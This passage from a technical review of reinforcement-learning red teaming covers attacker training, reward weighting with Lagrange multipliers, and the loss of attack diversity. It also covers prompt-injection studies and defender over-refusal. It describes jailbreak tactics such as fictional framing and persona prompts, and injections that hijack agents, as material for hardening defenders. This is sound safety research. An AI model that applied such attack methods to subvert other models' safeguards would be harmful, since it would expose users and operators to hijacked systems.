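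Thousands of failed attempts may reflect a weak attacker more than a robust target. Yin, Jin and colleagues' untrained attacker failed in all 5,600 attempts on GPT-6-Luna. Their attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra broke 47% of the same test cases within ten attempts each, although it had never trained on GPT-6-Luna.

A success by any valid attacker proves that a goal is possible, but repeated failures don't prove that it is impossible. The developer can rule out some goals by inspection, for example if the agent lacks a tool the attack requires. For the rest, the developer can try a stronger saved attacker or an easier target before setting the goal aside, and return to it after the attacker has improved.

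### Useful for the attacker or for the defender

The attacker and defender learn from different comparisons. The attacker compares several prompts written for one goal, and a defender trained with GRPO compares several replies to one prompt. Let q be the probability that a particular prompt makes the defender fail. It varies from prompt to prompt, and its average over the attacker's prompts for the goal is p. The learnability of the goal then splits into two parts:

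p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part is the variation between prompts, which lets the attacker learn which prompts work better. The second is the average variation between replies to the same prompt, which the defender can learn from but which is only noise for the attacker.

For a fixed success rate p, a goal that gives the attacker more signal gives the defender less, so two goals that both score 0.25 can be useful to opposite sides. If half the prompts for a goal always succeed and half always fail, the attacker has a clear signal, but every defender group contains identical outcomes. If every prompt succeeds half the time, the defender has a useful signal, but the differences the attacker sees between prompts are due to chance.

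A developer can separate the two by sampling several replies to each prompt, though this requires more calls to the defender. Prompts that always succeed remain useful if the defender learns from written refusals, as it does in *Active Attacks*, because the defender then doesn't have to produce a safe reply itself. Neither part of the formula measures harm, so a developer may also want to keep training on a dangerous goal after its score falls close to zero.

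### Solved goals that return

Learnability is also zero when the defender resists every attack on a goal, so a curriculum that selects goals by learnability stops training the defences that seem secure. Later training can then weaken those defences without anyone noticing.

Safety Self-Play is exposed to this because it removes a case after one good result. Its threshold is also lenient, since a judge score of 3 gives the defender a reward of 0.5, which is enough to remove the case, even though Wang and colleagues count a 3 as a defence failure in their evaluation. They show that cases from early training gradually disappear from the pool and conclude that the model has solved its old problems. But cases aren't tracked after they leave the pool, so their disappearance doesn't show whether the failures came back.

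*Active Attacks* keeps every successful attack and trains the final defender on the whole collection. Yun and colleagues say they do this to avoid bias towards the latest round. The precaution is sensible, but their main comparison doesn't test it separately.

Retesting a sample of solved cases each round takes less compute than training on all of them. A single reply to one old attack would miss a 10% failure rate nine times out of ten, so the developer should measure the rate across many cases. If 200 solved attacks had all returned to a 10% failure rate, sampling one reply to each would reveal about 20 failures on average, and the developer could put those attacks back into training.

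## Adjusting reward weights with Lagrange multipliers

Besides using a curriculum to change which goals the attacker practises on, a developer can change the reward for each attack. A weight on success that suited a weak target can leave the attacker pursuing only novelty against a stronger one. The developer can set a required success rate and use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during training while the attacker misses that rate and falls while the attacker meets it.

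### Deriving the update

With a fixed weight, the attacker maximises V + wS, where V is the average novelty of its attacks, S is its success rate and w is the weight. The constrained version of the problem is

maximise V subject to S ≥ d

where d is the lowest acceptable success rate. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

L = V + λ(S − d)

The attacker learns to make L as large as possible, while the training program adjusts λ to make L as small as possible. When S is below d, the bracket is negative and a larger λ lowers L. When S is above d, a smaller λ does. The slope of L with respect to λ is S − d, so a downhill step of size η gives

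λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − S))

Here d − S is the shortfall in the latest batch of attacks, and η sets how far λ moves for a given shortfall. The max(0, …) keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the attacker for failing. Since λd doesn't depend on the attacks, the attacker in effect maximises V + λS, the original reward with λ in place of w.

In the earlier example, strategy A had success 0.6 and novelty 0.2 against the original target, and strategy B had success 0.1 and novelty 0.6. A scored higher whenever the weight λ exceeded 0.8. With d = 0.5 and η = 1, λ falls by 0.1 after each update on A and rises by 0.4 after each update on B. λ therefore hovers around 0.8, and the attacker uses A for four updates in five, for an average success rate of exactly 0.5.

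The same rule corrects a weight that is too high. At a fixed weight of 8, the attacker chose A's familiar attacks over strategy C, which had a value of 0.55 for both success and novelty. A multiplier that starts at 8 falls by 0.1 per update because A exceeds the threshold, and after 11 updates C scores higher than A.

### When the threshold is out of reach

Hardening then cuts every success rate tenfold. The attacker is stuck on B, λ starts at 1, and d and η are unchanged.

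| Updates | λ | Strategy with the higher reward | Its success | Next change in λ | Novelty's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | B | 0.01 | +0.49 | 50% |
| 14 | 7.86 | B | 0.01 | +0.49 | 11% |
| 15 | 8.35 | A | 0.06 | +0.44 | 11% |
| 100 | 45.75 | A | 0.06 | +0.44 | 2% |

After 15 updates, λ passes 8 and A again scores higher than B, as the developer wanted. But A now succeeds only 6% of the time, and no mixture of A and B reaches the 0.5 threshold, so λ keeps climbing. With A in use, the Lagrangian is 0.2 − 0.44λ, which falls without limit as λ grows, so λ never settles.

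Strategy C has a hardened success of 0.055, and its novelty is still 0.55. If C were available, the attacker would switch to it after one update, which is a good result. After about 155 updates, however, λ would pass 70, and the attacker would switch from C to A to gain only half a success per hundred attempts. With the multiplier, the threshold has to be calibrated instead of the weight.

The example also assumes that the attacker still tries A occasionally. If it has collapsed onto B, raising λ provides no evidence that A works better, and about 85% of B's groups of 16 contain no success for λ to act on.

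### Caps, moving thresholds and slack

Capping λ at 10 would keep A ahead of B and leave novelty with about 9% of the total weight. It would also shorten the recovery. Suppose that after 100 updates the attacker finds a variant of A that succeeds 60% of the time. This is only 0.1 above the threshold, so without the cap λ takes 378 updates to fall from 45.75 to 8, compared with 20 updates from 10. But while λ stays at its cap, it is a fixed weight again. If hardening halves both success rates once more, A scores higher only when λ exceeds 16, so the attacker goes back to B.

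Lowering the threshold to an attainable level addresses the cause. The best recent success rate of any saved attacker against the current defender is a safer guide than the attacker's own recent average. If the threshold followed its own average, an attacker stuck on B would get a threshold near 0.01, meet it, and stay there. In the example, the best rate is A's 6%, which suggests d = 0.05.

The step size then has to change too, because B's shortfall is now only 0.04 and λ would take 175 updates to pass 8. If the developer divides the shortfall by d, λ rises by 0.8 per update and passes 8 after nine updates. A then exceeds the threshold by a fifth of d, so λ falls by 0.2 per update while A is in use. λ stays around 8, and A is used in four updates out of five, as it was against the original target.

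Sampling noise makes this less reliable at low success rates. If A's true rate is 6%, one point above the threshold, the rate measured in a batch of 256 attempts has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. More than one batch in five would move λ the wrong way, so the developer would have to average over several batches, which would make λ respond more slowly.

A slack term lets the attacker miss the threshold at a price. If s is the permitted shortfall, the attacker maximises V − (k/2)s² subject to S ≥ d − s, where k sets the price. For any given λ the best s is λ/k, and the update becomes

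λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − λ/k − S))

The extra term pulls λ down in proportion to λ's size, so λ settles at k(d − S). With k = 20, λ passes 8 after 31 updates and settles at 8.8, which keeps A ahead. If the penalty is ks, without the square, λ can never exceed k, so a cap is equivalent to a slack term with a linear penalty. Either way, someone has to choose k, and the right value depends on the target. After success rates halve again, k would have to be at least 35.

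### Adaptive weights against fixed ones

DiveR-CT (2024) is the most direct test of a multiplier on attack success. Its baseline is curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT) (Hong et al., 2024), which uses PPO to train the attacker on a sum of rewards and penalties with fixed weights. CRT rewards success, novel wording, novel meaning and unpredictable output, and penalizes gibberish and drift from the starting model.

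Zhao and colleagues kept CRT's novelty rewards and default weights but turned success and gibberish into constraints, each with its own multiplier. They measured success by the probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the target's reply. In their view, a reply that scores 0.96 is hardly a better find than one that scores 0.83, because the classifier is imperfect. They also expect an attacker that tries to maximize the score to learn the classifier's quirks.

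On a small GPT-2-based chatbot, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 produced success rates of 49%, 69% and 87%. The standard errors over three runs were all below one percentage point, compared with 1.3 to 5.5 points for fixed weights. The developer could therefore choose a success rate in advance, rather than adjusting a fixed weight by trial and error to reach it.

DiveR-CT also changes how the attacker is rewarded for novelty in meaning. CRT compares each attack with all earlier ones, so a new attack affects the average less as the history grows, and the attacker can repeat an unusual attack without losing much reward. DiveR-CT compares each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours, so repeated attacks soon have each other as neighbours and stop earning that reward. The ablations help separate the effect of this change from that of the multiplier. The variety scores estimate how many effectively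 different attacks a sample contains, and higher is better.

| Control of success | Novelty in meaning compared with | Success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.4 | All earlier attacks | 69% | 0.56 | 0.084 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | All earlier attacks | 69% | 0.90 | 0.117 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 16 nearest | 69% | 0.96 | 0.123 |
| Fixed weight of 0.4 | 16 nearest | 48% | 0.85 | 0.102 |
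| Threshold of 0.5 | 16 nearest | 49% | 0.97 | 0.128 |

The attackers in the first two rows use the same novelty measure and reach the same success rate, but the constrained attacker is clearly more varied. Although the 0.56 is noisy, with a standard error of 0.15, the last two rows differ in the same direction. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from constraining success. The gibberish constraint contributes little, since replacing it with an ordinary reward barely changed the scores.

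The first and fourth rows show why a fixed weight is hard to maintain. The weight on success is 0.4 in both, but changing a different reward cut the success rate from 69% to 48%. With a threshold, the success rate stayed at 69% after the same change.

### Safety-tuned targets

In the experiment closest to hardening, Zhao and colleagues replaced the chatbot with Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety. They left CRT's weight on success at its default of 1, which had given a success rate of 87% on the chatbot. CRT's success rate fell sharply on both Llama models while its attacks stayed varied, much as the attacker in the two-strategy example moves to B. The paper shows the drop only in a chart, without the rates, so its size is uncertain. DiveR-CT had a higher success rate than CRT on both models, and its attacks were more varied on most measures.

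Zhao and colleagues had to set the threshold again when they moved from the chatbot to the Llama models, though. They chose 0.6 to match the success rate of a third attacker, which they had trained only for success. Because that attacker had already reached that rate, the experiment doesn't show how DiveR-CT would behave with a threshold it couldn't reach.

Many of the successes may not have been real. The paper prints sample attacks on the Llama models with high toxicity scores, but several of them drew plain refusals and others drew harmless jokes. A multiplier raises the reward for whatever the classifier counts as a success, so if real successes become rare, it will push the attacker towards attacks that the classifier wrongly counts.

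The appendices give the settings. Both multipliers start at 1 and have a cap of 10, and the program divides the combined update by one plus their sum, so that a large λ doesn't make the attacker's steps too large. The update multiplies λ where the basic rule adds to it. Leaving out a small momentum term, it is

λ ← min(10, λ · exp(αλ(d − S)))

with α = 0.2. Three values of α, from 0.005 to 0.2, made little difference. In the run that Zhao and colleagues plot in detail, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there for roughly the first 200 steps, even though the target was an easy one.

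This rule changes λ quickly when λ is large and slowly when it is small. In the two-strategy example, λ would rise from 1 to above 8 in 10 updates, compared with 15 for the basic rule. But if λ had shrunk to 0.1 while attacks were easy, returning to 1 would take more than 90 updates, compared with 2 for the basic rule. That is a drawback against a hardening target, since the easy rounds come first.

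### Lag and oscillation

In DiveR-CT's training runs, the success score and the multiplier λ oscillated, with λ lagging slightly behind. This happens because λ rises for as long as the success score is below the threshold, so it peaks just as the score gets back to the threshold and the extra weight is no longer needed. The score then overshoots, and λ falls until the score has dropped to the threshold again.

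Zhao and colleagues think the waves help. They want a varied collection of attacks more than a good final attacker, and they suggest that each dip in λ lets the attacker explore and return with new topics. They did not compare runs with and without the waves. Timing would matter more in co-training, because a defender updated during a dip in attack success would train on weak attacks.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, found that the basic update depends heavily on its learning rate. A poor choice made the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilised the attacker's training. They replaced the update with one that minimises

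−y ln λ − (1 − y) ln(1 − λ)

where y is 1 if the attacker has just violated the constraint and 0 if it has not. Only the fact of a violation matters, and not its size. If violations occur on a share q of updates, the expression is lowest on average at λ = q, so the multiplier becomes a running estimate of how often the attacker breaks the constraint. Their charts show a steadier multiplier and fewer gibberish attacks, again without printed figures.

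This result is limited evidence about adversarial pressure because Zheng and colleagues used the multiplier to limit gibberish, gave attack success a fixed weight, and tested only GPT-2 models, which resist very little. The new update would stop λ from growing without limit by keeping it between 0 and 1, but in the two-strategy example the attacker stays on B unless λ exceeds 8. The developer would have to multiply λ by some constant to move the attacker off B, and that constant would act as a cap.

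### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to a familiar problem in control engineering. The basic update adds up past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Their remedy is to add a proportional term, which depends on the current shortfall, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the situation is getting worse. Translated to attack success, with e = d − S as the shortfall, each update computes

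I ← max(0, I + e)

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, S_previous − S))

where I is the accumulated shortfall and the three K values are constants. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the basic rule. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the attacker misses the threshold and withdraws that increase as soon as success recovers, which damps the waves. The derivative term responds to a fall in success even while the attacker is still above the threshold. That could suit red teaming, where a newly trained defender can cut the success rate from one batch to the next.

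In the stuck example, with K_I = 1, K_P = 4 and I starting at 1, λ passes 8 after 11 updates, compared with 15 before. But A also misses the threshold, so I keeps growing and λ still climbs without limit. The extra terms correct the timing of the response, but they don't help when the threshold can't be met.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. With the basic rule, contact with hazards oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the tasks. Raising K_I alone reduced the oscillation but also lowered the robots' rewards, because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding a proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the level of random noise and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I. In one task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

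These experiments are careful, with four runs per setting in the main comparison, but the hazards the robots faced did not learn. Measurement noise is also a problem. With 100 attempts per batch and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is five points, which K_P = 4 turns into random jumps of about 0.2 in λ. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both new terms for this reason, which made the response somewhat slower.

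If a developer multiplies every novelty reward by ten, λ has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, and all the K values need retuning. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the constraint's gradient to the same size as the reward's, so that λ = 1 always meant equal influence. In a simple navigation task, learning then looked almost the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

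### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO*, the method that AdvGRPO uses, also puts rewards on a common scale, but does so within each group of attempts. It applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately, takes a weighted sum of the resulting advantages, then rescales the totals to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the whole batch. GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises the sum within the group. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two attempts and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

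Liu and colleagues add an example with three attempts, in which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. They expect GDPO to produce one, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel, so a signal appears only if the weights differ.

As under GRPO with a single reward, a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, eight successes get 1 each, and a group with no successes gives no signal. (These figures use the standard deviation as AdvGRPO calculates it. The version in the *GDPO* example divides by one less than the group size and gives 3.75 and 0.97.) Normalisation gives rare successes extra weight immediately and needs no threshold, whereas a multiplier takes several updates to add that weight.

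Separate normalisation corrects only part of the imbalance. Suppose that the attacker tries A and B equally often in groups of 16. For A to become more likely relative to B, the weight on success must be above about 2 against the original target and about 11 against the hardened one. With raw rewards, the required weight rose from 0.8 to 8, so separate normalisation reduces a tenfold increase to less than sixfold. The remaining increase is partly because more than half of the groups against the hardened target contain no success, and in those groups only the novelty reward distinguishes A from B, and it favours B.

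A multiplier can be combined with separate normalisation by using λ as the weight on the normalised success reward. GDPO's final rescaling over the whole batch then helps with groups that contain no successes. In such a group, GRPO scales the novelty differences up to full size however large λ is. Under GDPO, with λ = 10 and an attacker that uses A, about 63% of groups contain a success. Their advantages are so large that the rescaling shrinks the novelty advantages in the all-failure groups to about an eighth of their normal size.

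Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation when training a model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The model learned to make better calls but never learned the format, which 0% of its test answers followed, compared with 81% under GDPO.

Mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues raise a problem for any method that works by changing reward weights. A model received one reward for correct answers and an easier one for staying within a length limit. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by less than 1.5 percentage points, and a clear effect appeared only when the weight was cut to a quarter. A multiplier adjusting that weight would change for many updates with no visible effect and then overshoot. When the length reward was given only for correct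 answers, behaviour changed steadily with the weight, and accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. An attacker that earned novelty rewards only for successful attacks might respond as steadily to changes in the novelty weight.

### When the defender is also training

DiveR-CT kept its target frozen while the attacker trained, so it did not test its multiplier on a defender that was also learning. Afterwards, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot once on the successful attacks paired with refusals, and DiveR-CT's attacks made it more robust than CRT's did. They did not send the attacker back against the hardened chatbot, which would have required the multiplier to adapt. RedRFT did not co-train a defender either.

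AdvGRPO did test separate normalisation, and its defenders were safer on average with it than without it. For that comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights in advance and used no multiplier. The benefit probably comes mainly through the attacker. Each of the defender's groups contains either attacks or harmless requests, so it has only one reward, and normalising one reward separately is the same as normalising the sum. Only the weights and the final rescaling can make a difference on the defender's side.

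Co-training would make a multiplier harder to tune. According to Stooke and colleagues, the proofs that multiplier methods converge rely on λ changing more slowly than the model it controls. But in co-training, λ also has to adjust quickly enough to track the defender. AdvGRPO's attacker gets ten steps before the defender changes, while the multiplier in the stuck example needed 15 updates to bring A back. A λ carried over from the previous turn reflects shortfalls against an earlier version of the defender. A developer could retest the saved attackers at each handover, reset d to a rate that one of them can reach, and clear the accumulated shortfall.

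A multiplier may be easier to use on the defender's reward, to keep over-refusal within a limit. The defender usually met that limit before adversarial training began, so it is more likely to be attainable. The Qwen2.5-7B defender in AdvGRPO complied with 95.6% of XSTest's harmless requests both before training and after training against a 7B attacker.

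## High success rates from narrow, invalid or misjudged attacks

Target bands, curricula and Lagrange multipliers all adjust the attacker according to its measured success rate, which can rise even as the attacks become less useful to the defender. The attacker may repeat one strategy that works, abandon its assigned goal for an easier one, or elicit harmless replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

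### Three runs in which the attacks narrowed

Tava tried to reproduce a loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in AdvGRPO. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, trained with GRPO and was rewarded only for success. The defender, Phi-4-mini, trained with DPO on the attacks that succeeded. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

After every attacker update, Tava converted the attacks on the 26 test goals into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the distance between them. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares the trained attacker with its untrained self:

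ADR = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

where d_b is the average distance between valid attacks on goal b, and the sums run over all goals. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks on each goal are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. The table gives the results for the three runs in order, with success measured on the first attempt against the untrained defender.

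| Round | ADR | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0.04, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.42, 0.04, 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.38, 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.85, 0.58, 0.77 |

By the end, the spread of the attacks had fallen by 37% to 39%, and the share of near-duplicates had risen from at most 4.5% before training to between 13% and 21%. Success kept rising in the second and third runs, but in the first it fell from 24 goals to 22 after round 8.

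Training the attacker widened its range of attacks at first, then narrowed it unevenly. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two in the second. In the first run it stayed above 1 for eight updates, and later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. A developer who checked variety only in the early rounds would have missed the narrowing.

Tracking the share of informative groups would not have revealed the problem either. That share rose from 0.39 over the first three updates to 0.89 over the last three. A single strategy that works some of the time is enough to make a group informative.

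The final figures are less certain for two reasons. Tava decided to stop partly because of budget, but only after seeing that the confidence intervals for ADR in all three runs were below 0.75, the threshold for reduced variety. Since ADR fluctuates, stopping then makes the result look firmer than it is. The attacks also grew longer, up to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR ended at 0.68 to 0.72. All three intervals were still below 1, but none was entirely below 0.75.

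Attackers with similar ADRs can also use different mixtures of strategies. The attackers in the first and third runs had almost the same ADR, but fictional or hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the final successes in the first run and only 32% in the third, where three other strategies each accounted for 17% to 30%. The third attacker may have used one preferred strategy for each goal but different strategies for different goals.

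### More variety under self-play

Liu and colleagues compared the attacker from Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic made up 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacker's output, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The fixed-defender attacker also kept returning to the same few topics, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seed prompts were about something else. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied by an embedding measure.

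Liu and colleagues also argue that the self-play attacks were more novel, citing the original model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. It was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on the others. This is weaker evidence of novelty than the tactic counts, since awkward writing also raises perplexity.

The two studies may not conflict, because their baselines differ. Tava compares an attacker after co-training with the same attacker before training, and an attacker could lose a third of its initial variety in co-training yet remain far more varied than one trained against a fixed defender. Tava includes no fixed-defender run, so it can't show whether co-training sped up or slowed the narrowing.

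The two studies also measure variety differently. ADR compares attacks on the same goal, while the tactic counts in Self-RedTeam cover attacks on many different seeds. An attacker that favors a different tactic for each goal could therefore look narrow in Tava's study and varied in Self-RedTeam.

The seed prompts could also matter. Tava's attacker practised on the same 96 harmful goals throughout each run. Self-RedTeam drew on 26,000 seeds, half of them harmless, and getting a model to refuse a harmless request takes a different kind of attack.

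The learning algorithm is another possible explanation. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, which compares each attack with the whole batch, so a lone success on a hard goal gets no more weight than a success on an easy one. GRPO gives the lone success extra weight, which could help one lucky strategy dominate. But GRPO doesn't always narrow a co-trained attacker this far. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a GRPO-based method to train an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and penalised attacks that resembled earlier successes. The researchers then removed the penalty, the co-training, or both. They scored variety as one minus the average similarity of 1,000 attacks, in wording and in meaning.

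| Attacker's training | Variety | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B (%) | Success against Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Co-training only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Co-training increased variety much more than the penalty did. The narrowest attacker was the most successful against the weaker target and the least successful against the stronger one, so ranking the attackers by success against Nemotron would have put them in exactly the wrong order. (The paper's text gives 2.8% for the last figure in the table, but the order is otherwise the same.) Tan and colleagues also put examples of nine rewriting techniques in the attacker's instructions, whereas Tava left the choice of strategy entirely to the attacker. The examples may have given Tan and colleagues' attacker more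 strategies to use when the defender learned to resist one.

Self-play alone did not keep attacks varied in Self-RedTeam. The attacker and defender normally reason in private before writing. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, the self-play attacker became the least varied of all, less varied even than the one trained against a fixed defender. The studies also differ in that Tava's attacker received no reward for reasoning. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so the cause of the different results is still unknown.

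### Whether the variety helped the defender

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, without an attacker. The table compares them with self-play defenders on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised as harmless ones and harmless requests that resemble attacks. All the defenders also had supervised training to preserve general helpfulness.

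| Defender | Failures on harmful requests (%), fixed prompts | Self-play | Compliance with harmless requests (%), fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

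Self-play reduced failures in all five models, but it also increased over-refusal, slightly in four and considerably in the fifth. The gains were less general than they appear in the table, since four of the five self-play defenders did slightly worse on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that instruct the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

Private reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal in the Llama models. Without the supervised training, self-play defenders that reasoned first complied with 85% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 53% for those that didn't. With the original safety training removed, the figures were 92% and 47%. The Qwen2.5-14B defender complied with about 95% with or without private reasoning.

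The comparison shows that training on generated attacks helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their variety. The fixed set contained only plain requests, both harmful and harmless, so defenders trained on it had no practice with disguised ones. They quickly became almost perfectly harmless on the training prompts, but this was weak evidence of how they would handle attacks. A direct test would train one defender on a narrow set of attacks and an identical defender on a varied set.

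### More injections and weaker agents

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, comes closer to that test. Zorz (2026), reporting on the study in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, wrote that AI agents retrained on a larger collection of successful injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests.

The researchers ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then retrained fresh copies of each model on each collection, using reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks new to the models, two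 of which could make about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate (%) of the most successful attack. Its last column uses injections from a third attacker, which the researchers built to find a wider range of strategies.

| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
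| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Only the first row shows a large gap between the two existing attackers, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 6% to 11% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those rows hardly test the effect of having more injections. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates are results from a stress test, not estimates of everyday risk.

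A larger collection is not harmful in itself. PIPETTE's attacker found the most injections, 8,299 against Qwen and 2,112 against Llama, and the agents trained on its collections were the most resistant in every row of the table. An agent can also have a low hijacking rate because it has become less capable. After supervised training on the two existing collections, the Llama agent completed about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, and an agent that can't finish its user's task may be unable to carry out an attacker's either.

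He and colleagues think that RL-Hammer and PISmith mostly reused a few strategies on new tasks. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a set of recurring strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained attacks from an outside source. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell as its collection of attacks grew. Since a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains, a falling score must partly reflect how the method summarises repetitive data.

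The researchers did not check the grader against human labels, and the collections differ in size and sampling as well as coverage. They present low coverage as a likely but unproven cause of the weaker agents. The procedure ran for a single round, so it shows what a defender gains from one batch of attacks but not how the variety of attacks changes as the defender keeps hardening.

### Rewarding new wording or new strategies

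The simplest remedy for narrowing is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for output that is hard to predict. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one on attackers trained for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. They applied the bonus to the first five tokens (words or parts of words), where they expected the attacker to commit to a strategy, and increased it when the attacker's reward was low.

The bonus raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. The researchers read the attacks and found more varied settings, such as documentaries and training courses instead of crime novels, but the attacker still wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A 50% larger bonus made the output incoherent. A second method, which rebalances each update to keep entropy steady, kept the output coherent and preserved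 the success rate, but left the attacks as similar to each other as before.

These methods act on individual tokens, which an attacker can vary without changing its strategy. With two equally likely words at each of 20 points in a template, it could write about a million texts that all work the same way. He et al. point out another drawback of PISmith's bonus, which is that it shrinks as rewards recover, so it encourages exploration less just as the attacker finds a strategy worth repeating.

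Novelty rewards that compare whole attacks, such as DiveR-CT's, which measures an attack's distance from its nearest neighbours, are harder to satisfy by swapping single words. Superficial changes can still increase them. RL-Hammer's attacker satisfied its diversity rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues therefore reward novelty at the level of strategies. If E is the grade for how fully known strategies explain an attack, the extra reward is

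success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the known strategies explain almost completely (E = 0.9) earns 0.1, one that uses mostly new methods (E = 0.2) earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. The program adds new strategies to the list as training proceeds and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to a strategy it used earlier.

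This is the most promising of these remedies, because the same attacker had the highest success rate in training and produced the most useful attacks for the defender. But the researchers did not train an otherwise identical attacker without the new reward. The reward also requires several model calls for every successful attack and gives no signal when no attack succeeds. He and colleagues expect that a fresh attacker would succeed too rarely against a hardened defender to start a second round.

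### Attacks that abandon their goal

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker trained against a fixed defender kept winning, but its faithfulness to the seed prompts dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues put the figure at about 60%. Their check would still pass an attack that replaced one harmful topic with another, so drift was probably more common than they measured.

The attacker drifted even though its reward included a bonus for staying faithful. When a bonus is added to the reward for success, the size it needs to be depends on the defender. Suppose success is worth 1 and faithfulness 0.5, and the judge checks only whether the reply is harmful. An easier, unfaithful request succeeds 90% of the time, even as the defender hardens.

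| | Faithful attack succeeds | Reward if faithful | Reward if unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original defender | 60% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Hardened defender | 20% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Drifting becomes the better choice once the target hardens, even though the bonus stays the same. If the reward is instead multiplied by faithfulness, the unfaithful attack gets zero reward in either row.

In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues multiply the prompt's attack score by its faithfulness to the goal and the reply's attack score by its relevance to that goal, so a harmful answer to a different question scores low. Tan and colleagues use a language model to check that each attack keeps the core meaning of its seed, which is stricter than comparing harmful with harmless, but they add the result to the score as a bonus instead of multiplying by it.

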